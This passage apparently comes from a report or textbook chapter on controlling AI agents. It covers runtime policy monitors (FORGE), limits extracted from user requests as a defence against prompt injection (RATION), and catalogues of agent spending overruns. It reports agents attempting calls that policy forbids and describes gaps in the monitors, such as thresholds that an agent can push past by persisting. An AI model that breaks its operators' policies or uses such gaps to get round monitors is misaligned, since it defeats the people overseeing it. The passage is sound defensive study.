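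No run reached the 50,000-token budget, so the budget itself can't have caused the savings. The variance of token use under the contract was 10.1 million, and a single run of 50,000 tokens among the 70 would have added (50,000 − 3,461)² / 70, or about 31 million. The savings must have come from the round limit, the messages or chance. Without a limit, a few very long runs dominate the average, as in Nabi and colleagues' experiment, and a cap on the number of rounds may be enough to prevent them.

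### Checking a company's policy before each call

A harness can also enforce categorical rules that depend on earlier events, such as a rule that a customer must confirm an order change before the agent makes it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that does this. It records messages, tool calls and results, and tracks which of these could have influenced others. Before each tool call, it uses this record to check the call against the company's rules, which are written in a logic language called Datalog. If a rule forbids the call, FORGE blocks it and sends the agent the reason.

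Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried each of 164 tasks four times with FORGE and four times without it. The agents had the company's policy in their prompts throughout.

| Tasks | One run succeeds: prompt only → FORGE | All four runs succeed: prompt only → FORGE |
|---|---|---|
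| Airline | 74.7% → 81.5% | 58.0% → 67.3% |
| Retail | 86.3% → 87.4% | 71.9% → 74.6% |

FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of model and airline task, and in 72 of the 342 retail combinations. So in about a fifth of the combinations, a strong model with the policy in its prompt tried at least once in its four runs to do something the formal rules forbade. Success on those 33 airline combinations rose by 31 points, which accounts for the whole improvement on the airline tasks. Evidently an agent that is told why its call was blocked often finds a permitted way to finish. However, Gemini's airline score fell from 82.5 to 81.0 percent.

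Some of the blocked calls lacked the customer's consent or a required identity check. An outcome-based score, like the original tau-bench's, can miss these breaches, but FORGE catches them because it checks the calls themselves. So the success rates don't measure how many successful runs without FORGE broke a rule.

A test with medical research agents counted breaches of a rule that agents had to register for approval before looking up drug labels. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 runs. With FORGE enforcing the rule, they made none, because blocked agents registered and tried again. All 15 runs reached the correct answer with or without enforcement. Average time per run rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE.

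FORGE guarantees only that the agent obeys the formal rules, provided that every relevant call passes through the monitor and its record is accurate. Someone still has to translate the company's policy into those rules. Palumbo and colleagues let a language model draft the translation but warn that it may leave out a condition or invent one, so they check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. This effort is practical for a policy that a company will use for months.

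### Taking limits from a user's request

There is no time for such a review when the limit is part of a request, as in "order printer paper, but don't spend more than 200 dollars". In *RATION*, by Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), a language model reads the request and the list of tools and writes the limits in a fixed format before the agent starts. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against them.

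The format has three kinds of limit. The first restricts a field to certain values, such as a single email recipient. The second caps the amount in each action, and the third caps a total or a count over the whole task. If the user asks the agent to send a report to Alice in at most two messages, the program counts the emails sent and blocks any after the second. It adds to its totals only when a call goes through, so blocked attempts don't use up the allowance.

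Du and colleagues designed the system mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker places new instructions for the agent in a web page or file. On the AgentDyn test, such attacks succeeded in 53.7 percent of runs without a defence. Limits on individual actions reduced this to 22.4 percent, and adding limits on totals reduced it to 9.1 percent. Agents also completed more of the users' tasks with both kinds of limit, 63.0 percent instead of 55.1 percent.

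These results show that extracted limits are often good enough to stop an attack, but not that the limits are correct. An attack that emails a stranger fails against any reasonable list of recipients. The success rates don't measure how often the language model turns "200 dollars in total" into "200 dollars per order". If it does, the checking program will enforce the wrong limit, and the agent can place five orders of 200 dollars without violating it. The program rejects limits that refer to nonexistent tools or fields, but this mistaken limit refers to real ones.

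The system can also run a task without any of the limits in the request. This happens when the language model's output is invalid and its one retry fails too. A user who has set a spending limit would probably rather have the agent stop and ask.

RATION adds thresholds that don't come from the request, such as the number of tool calls that similar tasks usually need. When the agent exceeds one, the program holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. An agent that persists can go from 10 calls to 15 and then to 22, so the threshold doesn't cap the total. RATION reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDyn from 5.9 to 1.4 percent but also lowered task completion from 63.6 to 57.3 percent.

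The refund shop is safest if a person writes the formal limits once. If customers or staff can set their own limits in conversation, the agent should show them the limit it extracted ("no more than 200 dollars in total, for this order only") and wait for them to confirm it.

### Overruns in systems that people use

Khan also compiled a catalogue of cases in which agents overspent outside the laboratory. It contains 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026, involving 21 frameworks for building agents. Each entry quotes a report on GitHub, a website where developers share code and discuss faults, and some record a loss in dollars. Another 47 entries aren't confirmed incidents. They include 28 gaps that the frameworks' maintainers acknowledged and 14 requests for missing budget features.

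A typical cause is a retry loop in which each attempt costs a few cents and nothing limits the total. Other recorded incidents involve frameworks with no spending cap, agents that drew on a shared budget at the same time, and costs that the operator couldn't see. Khan links 11 incidents to simultaneous spending from a shared budget, and his experiment reproduced the problem in all 30 runs.

Khan sorted the causes into eight groups, but when two people classified the entries independently, their agreement on the cause was only 0.44, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They agreed much better, at 0.84, on whether an entry was a confirmed incident, an acknowledged gap, a feature request or a borderline case. We can therefore be fairly confident that the overruns happened, but less confident about which causes are most common.

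Ye and Tan, citing an earlier account, describe a more expensive case from late 2025. Two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out when it received a $47,000 bill. That is about $4,300 a day, so even a generous daily cap would have stopped the loop on the first day.

Records like these show that overruns happen in software from unrelated developers, and sometimes how they start. They don't show how often overruns happen. Khan selected cases because an overrun had occurred, and he says the catalogue is not an estimate of prevalence. Calculating a rate from its 63 incidents would require the number of runs over the same period, which nobody has counted. The rate would be one in 1,000 if there had been 63,000 runs, and one in a million if there had been 63 million.

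The selection also distorts comparisons within the catalogue. People are more likely to report a loss of thousands of dollars than a loss of five dollars, so the recorded losses are probably larger than typical ones. A popular framework will collect more reports than an obscure one with the same fault. Companies that use closed software rarely describe their failures on GitHub, and Khan's catalogue doesn't cover them. A rise in reports from one year to the next could simply mean that more people use agents.

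The shop can measure its own rate by logging every run, including the uneventful ones, but it would need many runs. If the agent keeps to the daily limit for 30 days in a row, the true share of days with a violation could still be as high as 9.5 percent, because that rate would produce 30 clean days about one time in twenty (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). After 300 clean days, the same calculation gives 1 percent. Both figures assume that violations on different days are independent.

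Enforcement makes it harder to measure how well a model keeps to a limit on its own. If an agent is allowed three refunds and the harness rejects a fourth, the log records the attempt. If a mask removes the refund option after the third, the agent can't attempt another, and the log is the same whether or not the model would have obeyed the limit. A shop that runs its own model could record how much probability the mask removes at each step. A shop using a commercial interface that hides these probabilities would have to leave the refund option in the schema and let the harness reject the extra calls.
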